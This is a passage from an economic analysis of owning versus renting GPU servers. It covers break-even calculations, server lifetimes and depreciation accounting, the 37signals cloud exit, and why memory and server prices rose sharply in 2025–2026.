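Lenovo's white paper also compares owned servers directly with rented ones, and its headline result is that buying breaks even after 3.7 months of constant use. A server with eight H100s costs $250,142, plus $6.37 an hour for maintenance, power, cooling and colocation. Azure charges $98.32 an hour on demand for a similar server. The owner therefore saves $91.95 an hour and recovers the purchase price after 2,720 hours.

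Lenovo no longer sells that server, and the rent used in the comparison is unusually high. In the white paper's price list, AWS charges $55.04 an hour for the same number of H100s, which would raise the break-even time to 7.0 months. Azure's price for a five-year reservation would raise it to 10.4 months, and the October index price for completed neocloud rentals, $2.74 per GPU-hour, would raise it to about 22 months.

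Lenovo also says that break-even can come in as little as four months for workloads with more than 20% utilisation, but its calculation assumes that the server is never idle. At 20% utilisation, the server would take about 26 months to pay for itself, even against Azure's on-demand price.

Some of the white paper's omissions favour the cloud over Lenovo. It gives the server no resale value after five years, and it leaves out what cloud customers pay for storage, support and moving data out. It also leaves out staff costs. An extra $20,000 a year for staff would delay break-even by only a few days at Azure's price, but by almost four months at the neocloud price.

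An earlier edition, Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud*, put the break-even time at 11.9 months and left out staff, software licences and networking. The new edition puts it at under four months. Both editions compare eight H100s with a rent of $98.32 an hour, and the main change is the price of the server, which was $833,806 before discounts in the first edition and $250,142, the usual selling price, in the second. The new edition nevertheless presents the shorter time as a gain over earlier generations of hardware. The first edition used AWS's rent, which AWS had cut to $55.04 by the time of the second edition, which used Azure's instead.

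*Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments* (Rogers, 2025) was more favourable to renting. It put break-even utilisation at 38%, up from 33% before AWS cut its prices. Owen Rogers studies cloud costs at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and so has no obvious reason to prefer the public cloud. The 12% and the $22 in the table follow from the other figures by the break-even rule.

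| | Lenovo | Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| Date of rents | December 2025 | August 2025 |
| Rent per hour, eight H100s | $98.32 (Azure, on demand) | $59 (average of hyperscalers and neoclouds) |
| Cost of owning, per hour | $12.08 | About $22 |
| Break-even utilisation | 12% | 38% |

(Rogers gives the $59 as a monthly price, but it makes sense only as an hourly price for a whole server.) The lower rent and the higher cost of owning each account for about half the gap. The cost of owning probably covers more than Lenovo's does. Rogers (2025), in *Cloud a viable choice amidst uncertain AI returns*, stressed that large GPU clusters need customised data centres and highly skilled staff. Uptime Institute (2025) concluded that, among companies that train their own models, only the heaviest users would keep dedicated hardware busy enough for it to cost less than the cloud.

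Rogers also thought cloud providers were unlikely to raise GPU prices, because doing so would lose them their customers' trust. AWS then raised the price of reserving GPUs twice in 2026. If rental prices rose 20% and the cost of owning stayed the same, the 38% threshold would fall to 32%.

Prices vary widely around the $59 average. TechRadar's *The hidden mathematics of AI* gives about $2 an hour for an H100 at a neocloud and close to $8 at hyperscalers. The right comparison is with the price of whatever the company would actually rent. For a bank that would only use Azure, that is Azure's price, but a study based on $98.32 is of little use to a start-up that would happily use a neocloud.

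### A company that left the cloud

Dropbox is a famous early example of a company that moved to its own hardware, and a more recent one is 37signals, a small software firm that makes the project-management tool Basecamp. *Those Who Left the Cloud Made a Killing* (2026), an essay by a developer of software for companies that run their own databases, reports that 37signals was paying $3.2 million a year for cloud services in 2022. The firm spent about $700,000 on servers in 2023 and moved seven applications to them in six months. By 2024 its cloud bill had fallen to $1.3 million, all of it for Amazon's storage service, S3, under a contract that ran until mid-2025.

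The company then bought 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes) of flash storage for $1.5 million. The Stack reported that David Heinemeier Hansson, the company's co-owner and chief technology officer, expected the system to cost less than $200,000 a year after that, compared with $1.5 million a year for S3. On those figures, the purchase would pay for itself in about 14 months. Hansson projected in *Cloud Exit FAQ* that the whole move would save nearly $10 million over five years.

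37signals had to move about five billion files out of Amazon's cloud. Amazon's usual charge for moving data out, called an egress fee, would have been about $250,000. Amazon now waives the fee for customers who leave, but Jeremy Daer, the programmer in charge, explained in 37signals' *Moving Mountains of Data off S3* that they must remove everything before a deadline. 37signals negotiated 90 days. Outside services would have cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the firm wrote its own copying tool and redesigned it several times. It also set up a dedicated network connection for the job.

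37signals didn't hire anyone for its operations team, according to *Those Who Left the Cloud Made a Killing*. But its existing staff put a lot of work into the move off the cloud, and savings calculated from cloud bills and hardware prices don't include that work.

Rising hardware prices have since made the purchase look even better. According to the same essay, Hansson wrote in 2026 that the $1.5 million storage system now had a list price of $19 million. The twelvefold increase is probably exaggerated, because it compares what 37signals paid with a list price, which large buyers rarely pay. The essay also cites flash memory price forecasts that compound to roughly a threefold rise between September 2025 and June 2026.

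If S3 still cost $1.5 million a year, storage at three times the original price would pay for itself in about three and a half years instead of 14 months. 37signals could have paid up to about $6.5 million for the storage and still broken even over five years. At $19 million, staying with Amazon would have been cheaper. The essay's author still recommends leaving the cloud, but quotes a friend as saying "That road is closed now." The friend's company had saved over 100 million yuan in two years by leaving.

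37signals was unusually well placed to leave the cloud. It already had space in two data centres and an experienced operations team, and Daer had worked on about half a dozen storage migrations over 15 to 20 years. Its customers pay by subscription, so its demand is probably steady. A firm with unpredictable demand and no experienced operations team is less likely to try leaving. If it tries and fails, it has little reason to publicise the result, whereas Hansson has promoted his company's move for years. Companies that use the threat of leaving to negotiate a large discount rarely publish their figures either. The 37signals case is good evidence that a similar firm can save millions, but a collection of such cases would greatly overstate what the average cloud customer could save.

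### Which assumptions matter most?

The table starts from Lenovo's comparison of its H100 server with Azure and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The neocloud rent is again $2.74 per GPU-hour.

| Changed assumption | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Cost of capital of 8% | 14% |
| $20,000 a year for staff | 15% |
| Three-year life instead of five | 16% |
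| AWS's on-demand rent | 22% |
| Server price from the earlier edition | 26% |
| Neocloud rent | 55% |
| Neocloud rent, cost of capital, staff and three-year life | 90% |

The result depends most on the rental price used for comparison. At Azure's on-demand price, Lenovo could have included interest and staff and still found a large advantage for owning. At the neocloud price, those omitted costs matter much more, and assuming a three-year life further raises the share of time the server must be busy to break even. With all of these changes, that share reaches 90%, which few companies could manage.

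The results of studies that count tokens also depend on how fast they assume the hardware produces them. Pan and colleagues assume that one A100 chip produces 190 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Lenovo uses a benchmark result of about 3,800 tokens a second per H100 for a model of the same size, which is 20 times as many. The H100 is a faster chip, but most of the gap probably comes from the benchmark sending the server many requests at once, which lets each chip work on them together. A company with a handful of users is likely to get a speed closer to Pan's figure, while a busy public service is likely to get one closer to Lenovo's.

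## How long does a server keep its value?

Anyone comparing owning with renting has to assume a life for the server, and "life" can mean three things. A server's physical life ends when it fails. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in the accounts. Its economic life ends when a newer machine can do the same work for less than the old one costs to run. A buyer needs to estimate the economic life, but accounting lives are easier to find because companies publish them.

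### Physical life

GPUs rarely fail for good within the first five years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites replacement records from Delta, a cluster at the US supercomputing centre NCSA. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. Those are annual rates of 0.36% and 0.82%, although the H100 rate is based on only two replacements. Even if 0.82% of GPUs failed every year, about 96% would still work after five years. At that rate, a company with a single eight-GPU server would have a 28% chance of losing at least one GPU in five years. Small owners rarely keep spares, so failures matter more to them.

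People also cite a much higher failure rate, about 9% a year. It comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, where faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions. Most memory errors need only a restart, after which the card can be used again.

Cloud providers usually retire chips that still run. According to Zeoli, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026 after nine years, Azure retired the V100 after eight, and both dropped the K80 after about seven. A chip can also fall out of use because new software doesn't support it. In August 2025, Nvidia stopped supporting the V100's generation in new versions of CUDA, the software programmers use to run work on its GPUs. An owner can keep using the chip with older software, but new AI models may not run on it.

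### When to replace a working server

An owner should replace a server when

old server's running cost ÷ its work > new server's full cost ÷ its work

The full cost of a new server includes its purchase price, but what the owner paid for the old one doesn't count because that money can't be recovered. If the old server can be resold, any resale value it would lose over another year counts as a running cost.

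A faster chip does not by itself make an older server obsolete. The example server from earlier costs $60,000 a year to run, while a new one costs $160,200 a year including the purchase. If both have the same running costs and the old one has no resale value, replacing it pays only if the new one does at least 2.7 times as much work.

A chip shortage lengthens a server's economic life because it raises the price of a replacement. If new servers cost 30% more, a new one has to do 3.2 times as much work to justify replacing the old one. If no new servers are available, the old one should be kept running as long as its work is worth more than $60,000 a year. The shortage also raises resale prices, which may persuade the first owner to sell early, but the buyer then keeps the machine running.

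The economic life of the same chip also differs from owner to owner. The small company in the example pays $0.86 per GPU-hour in running costs. A more efficient operator, with the hosting bill that Patel and Nishball estimated in 2023, would pay about $0.32. If the rent for an old chip falls to $0.60, the small company would save money by switching its server off and renting, while the efficient operator could still make money from the same model of chip.

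Scarce electricity can shorten or lengthen the time a server is worth keeping. If an old server takes up power that a new one could use more profitably, the lost profit is a cost of keeping it. But many older buildings can't power or cool the newest racks, so an old server there doesn't take the place of a better one.

### What lifetime does to the break-even point

The table shows the break-even utilisation of the example server at a rent of $4.00 per GPU-hour. Only the server's life and resale price change.

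| Years of use | No resale value | Resale at 20% of the price | Resale at 40% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 68% | 59% |
| 5 | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| 7 | 49% | 46% | 42% |

Keeping a server for five years instead of three lowers the break-even point by 20 percentage points, but keeping it for seven instead of five lowers it by only eight more. The difference between three and five years can therefore decide whether to buy at all, while a buyer who is sure of five years doesn't need to worry much about whether the server will last seven.

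Resale matters most when the owner replaces the server early. A company that sold the server for about $179,000 after three years would have the same yearly cost as one that kept it for five years and then scrapped it. Pessimistic comparisons are sometimes based on a three-year life with no resale value, which makes sense only if the server would by then be nearly worthless to other buyers too.

Many owners replace servers well before five years. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives the Uptime Institute's figures for how long data-centre operators typically keep servers.

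| Year | Average months before replacement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 36.5 |
| 2020 | 39.4 |
| 2023 | 44.0 |
| 2026 | 40.8 |

Donnellan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to Intel, the largest maker of server processors, because its new chips before 2023 didn't improve enough to justify replacing old ones. Intel and its competitor AMD have since released better chips, and operators have also been buying denser servers for AI and scientific computing. Both explanations fit the replacement rule. If the example server were kept for 41 months and then had no resale value, its break-even utilisation would be 71%.

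Operators differ widely in how long they keep servers. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, a third of operators replace servers after three years or less, while 18% keep them for six years or more. These shares are hard to reconcile with an average of 41 months. Two thirds of the operators answered four years or longer, so the remaining third would have to replace their servers after well under a year to produce that average. The average probably depends on how Uptime converts ranges of years into months, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

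The survey also covers all kinds of servers, most of them in companies' own data centres, and provides little information about AI chips. Its questions covered usual practice in spring 2026, so its results may not reflect companies' recent decisions to keep servers longer because of the shortage.

### The lives in companies' accounts

The large cloud companies assume longer server lives than most of these operators report. A longer assumed life reduces depreciation, the part of a server's price that a company charges against profit each year.

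| Company | Life now used for servers | Changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5–6 years | 4 to 5 years in 2022; 5 to 6 in 2024; some equipment back to 5 in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | 3 to 4 years by 2021; 4 to 6 in 2022 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 6 years | 3 to 4 years by 2021; 4 to 6 by 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | 4 to 4.5 years in 2022; 4.5 to 5 in 2023; 5 to 5.5 in 2025 |
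| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 years in 2023 |

Microsoft's range comes from its annual report for the year to June 2026, which doesn't give a separate figure for GPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported Alphabet's six-year figure in November 2025. Microsoft lengthened useful lives again in July 2026, but only for buildings, from 15 years to 25, according to its *FY26 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference Call*.

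These changes greatly affect reported profit. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, a compilation from company filings, shows that Amazon's move from four years to five cut depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022, and the move to six cut it by $3.2 billion in 2024. Amazon attributed the 2022 change to improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre design. Meta's latest extension reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $1.00 to its earnings per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

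Amazon then partly reversed course. In its annual report for 2025, Amazon (2026) said it had shortened the life of some servers and network equipment from six years to five because technology, particularly AI, was developing faster. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year. Calcbench's *On Amazon and Server Lifespans* (2025) notes that Amazon had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Hudson Labs lists recent changes at seven companies, and Amazon is the only one that shortened a useful life. Kyndryl, DigitalOcean and Fastly, for example, all went from five years to six.

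### Burry's charge

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of writing off their equipment too slowly. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that companies were assuming longer useful lives for their equipment while buying chips that Nvidia replaces with new models every two to three years.

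A longer accounting life changes when a server's cost appears in a company's accounts, not how much cash the company spends. If a company writes off a $400,000 server over six years, it charges about $66,700 a year. If the server turns out to be worthless after three years, the company has overstated its profit by that amount in each of those years and must then record a $200,000 loss.

In the first quarter of 2026, AWS earned an operating profit of $14.2 billion on sales of $37.6 billion, after $7.3 billion of depreciation and similar charges. Halving the assumed life of everything it owns would roughly double that charge and cut its operating margin from 38% to about 18%. This is a harsher assumption than Burry's, because the charge includes buildings. AWS would still make a profit, but investors might value it very differently.

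In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an analysis for investors, Cooper (2026) isn't convinced that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Accounting rules base an asset's life on how long the particular company expects to use it, so two companies can honestly give different lives for the same server. A company that sells its servers after three years should subtract the expected resale price before calculating depreciation, which narrows the gap in depreciation between a short life and a long one. Managers who choose too long a life will later have to explain a loss to shareholders, as Amazon did.

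That last argument is the weakest, since a manager may care more about this year's profit than about a loss four years from now. But the first argument explains why Amazon and Meta could move in opposite directions around the same time. Amazon rents most of its servers to customers who can ask for newer ones, while Meta mostly decides for itself which work to run on old hardware.

Cooper is more critical of the accounting rules. International rules require a company to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately, but US rules don't. Suppose a $400,000 system consists of $300,000 of GPUs that last four years and $100,000 of power and cooling equipment that lasts twelve. Depreciating the whole system over its cost-weighted average life of six years gives a charge of $66,700 a year. Depreciating the parts separately gives $83,300 a year for the first four years. A company could therefore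 report too little depreciation early on even if its estimates were honest and correct on average.

Fortune (2026) reported a version of Burry's case from another critic, Brightman, who claims that the real life of AI hardware is much shorter than five or six years. He considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers operating costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. This is a good test of whether the purchase was worthwhile, but it understates the hardware's economic life, because an owner who has already paid for a server will keep running it as long as the revenue covers the costs that switching it off would save.

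### A long life with most of the income at the start

Zeoli thinks both sides of this dispute are arguing about the wrong thing. In his view, six years isn't too long, but the usual method of depreciation charges the same amount every year even though a GPU earns most of its money early.

Suppose the example server is always busy and its rent starts at $4.00 per GPU-hour, then falls by 25% a year.

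| Year | Rent per GPU-hour | Income after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $220,300 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $150,200 |
| 3 | $2.25 | $97,700 |
| 4 | $1.69 | $58,300 |
| 5 | $1.27 | $28,700 |
| 6 | $0.95 | $6,500 |
| 7 | $0.71 | −$10,100 |

The owner should run the server for six years, so a six-year accounting life is correct. But 83% of the income arrives in the first three years. After year three, the server's book value would still be $200,000, while its remaining income would be worth only about $84,000 at an 8% cost of capital. If rents stayed level instead, equal yearly charges would match the server's loss of value much more closely.

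The dispute therefore depends more on how fast a chip's rental price falls while it is in use than on when its owner switches it off.

### What older chips earned in 2026

Through most of 2026, older chips earned far more than Burry's argument implies. The H100 came out in 2022, but in August its median posted rent was still 54% of the rent for the much newer B200, according to Akash Network's figures. In October, the index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, more than three times the running cost in the example. By the replacement rule, the H100 was still far from the end of its economic life.

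Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported in August that CoreWeave had signed contracts running into 2029 for the A100, a chip from 2020. Nvidia also argues that its older chips in general still earn money, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA’s Older GPUs Still Earn Rent*. Both companies have an obvious interest in long chip lives. A signed contract is better evidence than a forecast, but it shows only that some A100s will still be in use in 2029. Their value depends as much on the rent they earn as on how long they stay in use.

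One reason for the demand is that older chips can run open models well enough. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September paper from a firm that publishes computing price indices, estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth the cost of a comparable closed model. Companies can run such models on rented GPUs for $0.12–$0.35 per million output tokens if they keep the GPUs fully busy. SiliconANGLE argued in 2025 that chips bought to train models can later be used to run them. theCUBE Research nevertheless expects Nvidia's faster pace to shorten accounting lives from six years to about five.

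Resale prices are harder to observe than rents, partly because many owners aren't free to sell. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *The Second Contract* that loan agreements bar CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale, from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Owners also rarely move installed racks. An old server's value to such a company depends on the rent the company can get for it once the first customer's contract ends.

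A server's remaining value rises and falls by a much larger percentage than the rent, because the owner has to pay for power, space and repairs even when rents fall. If an owner rents out eight H100s 90% of the time at $2.74 an hour each and pays the example's running costs, two more years of use are worth about $201,000. At half that rent, they are worth $47,000, which is 77% less.

The high rents of 2026 are also a product of the shortage. They are strong evidence against the claim that AI chips are always worthless after three years, but a buyer can't use them to predict what a three-year-old chip will earn when new ones are plentiful. Unsold servers and falling rents in late November suggest that new chips may be plentiful soon. A careful buyer in 2026 might assume five years of use and little or no resale value.

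### Who pays for a wrong guess?

An owner bears the whole risk of misjudging how long a server will stay useful. If a company buys the example server expecting five years of use but gets only three, each available GPU-hour costs $3.07 instead of $2.29. If it gets seven years, the cost falls to $1.95.

A customer who rents by the hour can switch to a newer chip as soon as one does the work for less, leaving the provider with the old one. The provider tries to charge for this risk in the hourly rent. If it overestimates the chip's life and sets the rent too low, its shareholders in effect subsidise the customer. If the chip lasts longer than expected, the provider keeps the extra income, unless competition forces it to cut prices.

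A multi-year reservation shifts the risk of a better chip to the customer, but only until the contract ends. Suppose a provider buys the example server and rents it to one customer for three years at $2.50 per GPU-hour, whether or not the customer uses it. The provider still hasn't recovered its costs after three years. To do so, it must earn $1.90 per GPU-hour in years four and five, or about $1.58 if the server stays in demand for a sixth year. If nobody rents the server after the contract ends, the provider is about $130,000 short.

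CoreWeave's lenders have accepted some of this risk too. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the GPUs are written down in equal steps over six years under their loan agreements, with no allowance for resale value. A provider's bargaining position when contracts end also depends on how many customers it has. Microsoft, which has its own data centres, accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. The largest customer's share fell to 40% in the first half of 2026, which should make it easier for CoreWeave to refuse a low offer.

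Amazon's AI contracts usually last at least five years, so Amazon is exposed only if it was counting on income after they end. Some of the risk is also moving to landlords. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), by the rating agency Moody's, reports that US data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but that hyperscalers are now signing shorter ones because of AI, with terms that match the life of the computing equipment and options to renew. A hyperscaler that decides not to replace worn-out or obsolete chips can leave, and the landlord has to find another tenant. Landlords often demand a financial backstop for such leases, which puts part of the risk back on the hyperscaler.

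## Why did server prices jump in 2025 and 2026?

Server prices rose sharply from late 2025, mainly because memory became much more expensive. Based on figures from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, server DRAM will cost about six times as much by the end of 2026 as it did in mid-2025. Few buyers had reason to expect this. TrendForce had earlier forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would fall 8–13% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%*.

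### How AI chips made ordinary memory scarce

AI chips process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so chip designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. Three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM and HBM. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) point out in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that both types of memory come off the same production lines, so making more HBM means making less ordinary DRAM.

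A memory maker produces fewer gigabytes when it switches wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) from DRAM to HBM. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of DRAM, a maker that switches 10% of its wafers loses 10% of its output in DRAM and gains only 3.3% in HBM.

AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM than before because they have more CPUs per GPU, and each CPU needs its own memory. They traditionally had one CPU for every eight GPUs, but TrendForce noted in May 2026 that newer designs have one for every four, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two.

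In October 2025, HBM cost over four times as much as DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). Ordinary DRAM prices then rose so fast that, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), the two sold for nearly the same price by the second quarter of 2026, although HBM costs about three times as much to make. Because makers could by then earn more from ordinary DRAM, the shortage that began with HBM is now pushing up the price of HBM too, and its buyers will have to pay more to keep their share of the wafers.

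Memory makers were slow to add capacity. Samsung and SK hynix, which together have about 70% of the DRAM market, told investment banks in late 2025 that they would expand cautiously, according to TrendForce News' *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025). Whether they were being prudent or deliberately restricting supply is disputed. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that DRAM makers' investment would grow by only 14%, to $61.3 billion, and would focus on better manufacturing processes and HBM rather than extra capacity.

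The three big memory makers have since changed course, and the consultancy Deloitte expects their capital spending to more than quadruple between 2024 and 2027. But a memory factory often takes three to five years to build and bring to full production, so Deloitte doesn't expect the new supply until 2029 or 2030. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association, projects that the world's memory factories will process 4.2 million wafers a month in 2027, up from 4.1 million in 2026. Memory output can grow faster than the number of wafers, because newer processes fit more memory on each one.

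A small shortage of memory caused a large rise in its price. *Forecast*, a Gartner summary from March (Pant, 2026), put the 2026 DRAM shortfall at 6.3% and the resulting price rise at 125%. Servers can't run without memory, and there is no substitute for it. A company that has spent $300,000 on GPUs will therefore pay a very high price for the memory it needs to run them. Cloud providers are also less sensitive to price than the phone and computer makers that led earlier booms, according to I-Connect007's *AI-Fueled Supercycle Propels Memory Market Revenue*.

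### The price of server DRAM

The table shows contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with memory makers, usually for a quarter at a time. The 2025 figure is from TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), and the quarterly figures are from an August 2026 TrendForce table that Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reproduces. The last column compounds the midpoints.

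| Period | Change in price | Price at end of period (mid-2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | +64% | 164 |
| First quarter of 2026 | +93–98% | 321 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +53–58% | 499 |
| Third quarter of 2026 (estimate) | +13–18% | 576 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | +3–8% | 608 |

The figure in the last row may be too low, since by the end of September TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices as a whole to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter. Prices for server flash storage rose similarly, by about 35% in late 2025 and a projected 235% in 2026.

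Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the rise. In late October 2025, TrendForce raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. A month later it expected 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) then raised the forecast for the following quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. A company that delayed an order in October because the forecast looked mild would have paid about three times as much for memory by spring.

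### Why ordinary servers rose more than AI servers

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that prices of GPU servers had risen by at least 20–30% and those of CPU servers had at least tripled, according to a summary by Faisal (2026), *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices*. Both figures are rough because they come from one person familiar with the market. Ferreira describes the servers that tripled in price as memory-heavy.

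The gap is about what arithmetic would predict. If nothing else in the server changes in price,

new price ÷ old price = 1 + DRAM's old share of the price × (rise in DRAM price)

where a sixfold price counts as a rise of 5. The shares in this example are illustrative.

| | Memory-heavy ordinary server | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Price in mid-2025 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| DRAM's share of that price | 40% ($8,000) | 5% ($20,000) |
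| Cost of the same DRAM at six times the price | $48,000 | $120,000 |
| New price of the server | $60,000 | $500,000 |
| Rise | 200% | 25% |

The AI server's price still rises by more in dollars. Most ordinary servers hold less memory than the one in the table, so their prices won't have tripled. If memory makes up 59% of a server's parts cost after memory prices rise sixfold, the total parts cost has roughly doubled.

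The prices buyers pay can understate the increase, because buyers have been settling for less memory. Some systems have gone from modules of 96 or 128 gigabytes to modules of 32 or 64, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). With half the memory, the ordinary server in the table would cost $36,000, which is still 80% more than the server with full memory cost in 2025.

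AI server prices may now catch up somewhat. According to TrendForce, the contract price of HBM4, the newest generation of the high-bandwidth memory used in GPUs, stayed flat from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, so this memory has added little to the increases so far. TrendForce thinks HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027. If HBM accounts for 10% of an AI server's price, that would add 7–14% to that price.

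Manufacturers that build servers for companies such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle have already notified some of Nvidia's largest customers of higher prices. Servers with Nvidia chips that ship from early 2027 will in many cases cost over 15% more, according to Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*.

### Paying more after signing

Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were among the AI server makers that raised prices after customers had signed, according to the Financial Times. The increases were typically 25–45%, and customers who refused risked losing the hardware. Trading firms such as Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading, which build their own data centres, were especially exposed, according to HardverFokusz.hu's Hungarian summary, *Drasztikus áremelés az AI-szerverek piacán* (2026). A 25–45% increase would add $100,000–$180,000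 to the price of the example server after the company had decided that buying was worthwhile.

One of these disputes has reached court, and the fullest account is *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价，算力争夺战正在改写采购规则* (刘, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. XTX Markets, a British trading firm, agreed to buy 1,680 servers with Nvidia GPUs from Dell for about $549 million, or $327,000 each, for its data centre in Kajaani, Finland. It paid about $5 million more to lock in the price. Dell later asked for another $62–70 million because component prices had risen, and XTX sued in Ireland in June 2026.

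XTX argues that it had already paid for certainty about the price. Dell says it can't absorb tens of millions of dollars in extra costs alone. XTX has put $70 million in escrow so that deliveries can continue. The court scheduled the hearing for December and had not ruled as of late November.

The demand is 11–13% of the contract, well below the increases other buyers reported. The $5 million was less than 1% of the price, which now looks very cheap if it does protect the buyer. A victory for XTX would mostly help buyers who had negotiated a fixed price. Dell's standard US terms, dated 13 November, let the company raise the price of an accepted order or cancel it before shipping if materials are short or manufacturing costs rise. Lenovo's terms also let it change the price of a confirmed order. A separate written agreement overrides either company's terms.

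In February, HPE cut the time some server quotes stayed valid from 30 days to 14 and reserved the right to change the price until the order shipped. In June it restored the 30 days for orders through its resellers, and in August it promised not to reprice those orders if they were worth less than $1 million. Smaller buyers could therefore again get a firm price from at least one maker, but only after most of the price increase had happened.

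Payment terms have also changed. Lenovo's chief financial officer said that some customers who used to ask for 30 days to pay now offered the full price in advance to be sure of getting servers. A company that pays $400,000 six months early gives up about $16,000 at an 8% cost of capital. This is a cost of owning that the server's price doesn't include.

### Who has reserved the memory?

A long-term supply agreement reserves part of a memory maker's future output for one buyer. In January 2026, large cloud providers and server makers in North America and China were negotiating one-year agreements. By July, several US cloud providers had signed multi-year agreements that limited price rises. TrendForce expected later price increases to affect mainly customers without such agreements, and any memory the cloud providers bought beyond the agreed amounts.

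Micron's agreements also run for several years, and many are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer must pay even if it no longer wants the memory. By October 2026 Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 output, and most of its talks with customers were about 2028, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026). Micron is the smallest of the three big makers, so its figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole market.

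When memory makers reserve output for some buyers, any shortage falls on the rest. Suppose customers want 100 units of memory, makers produce 94, and three quarters of that output (70.5 units) is reserved. The customers without an agreement want 29.5 units but get 23.5, so they face a 20% shortage when the overall shortage is 6%.

Server makers sign some agreements themselves but often have less leverage than cloud providers. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported in November that makers of servers for businesses had weak bargaining power and that their memory stocks were falling fast. In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, US cloud providers' memory stocks grew because they didn't have enough CPUs to finish their servers. They kept buying memory anyway because they expected a worse shortage in 2027.

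A mid-sized company rarely negotiates with Samsung. It buys a server from Dell or extra memory from a firm that assembles modules, so its supply depends on what those suppliers can obtain. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) reports that Gerry Chen, general manager of the module maker Team Group, warned that module makers face tighter supply in 2027 as more long-term agreements are signed. TrendForce expects the supply of standard server modules to grow by only 15–20% that year, much more slowly than shipments of server CPUs.

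This supports Jassy's claim that the largest buyers come first. They get priority partly because they commit to large volumes years ahead and accept the risk that they won't need them. If memory prices collapse, a cloud provider with a take-or-pay contract may still have to pay for expensive memory while a small company buys the same parts cheaply. While prices stay high, the agreements protect their holders from the shortage and part of the price rise.

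### How much do cloud providers spend on memory?

TrendForce estimates that memory will take 47% of the major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The figures cover DRAM and flash storage, and TrendForce names HBM as a main reason for the increase. It doesn't list the companies or explain how it counts the HBM inside AI chips they buy from Nvidia.

The 2027 figure is hard to believe. Suppose cloud providers' capital spending is 100 in 2026 and, as TrendForce expects, 150 in 2027. Spending on memory would then rise from 47 to 102, while spending on everything else, including processors, networks, buildings and power, would fall 9% during a construction boom, from 53 to 48.

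Deloitte cites lower estimates, which put memory at roughly 30% of hyperscalers' data-centre spending in 2026 and 36% in 2027. If total spending in 2026 is set at 100 and grows at the same rate, spending on everything else would rise from 70 to 96, which is much more plausible. Memory is clearly a large cost for cloud providers, but the 68% figure is too doubtful to use in estimating how much they will have to raise their rents.

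### When will prices fall?

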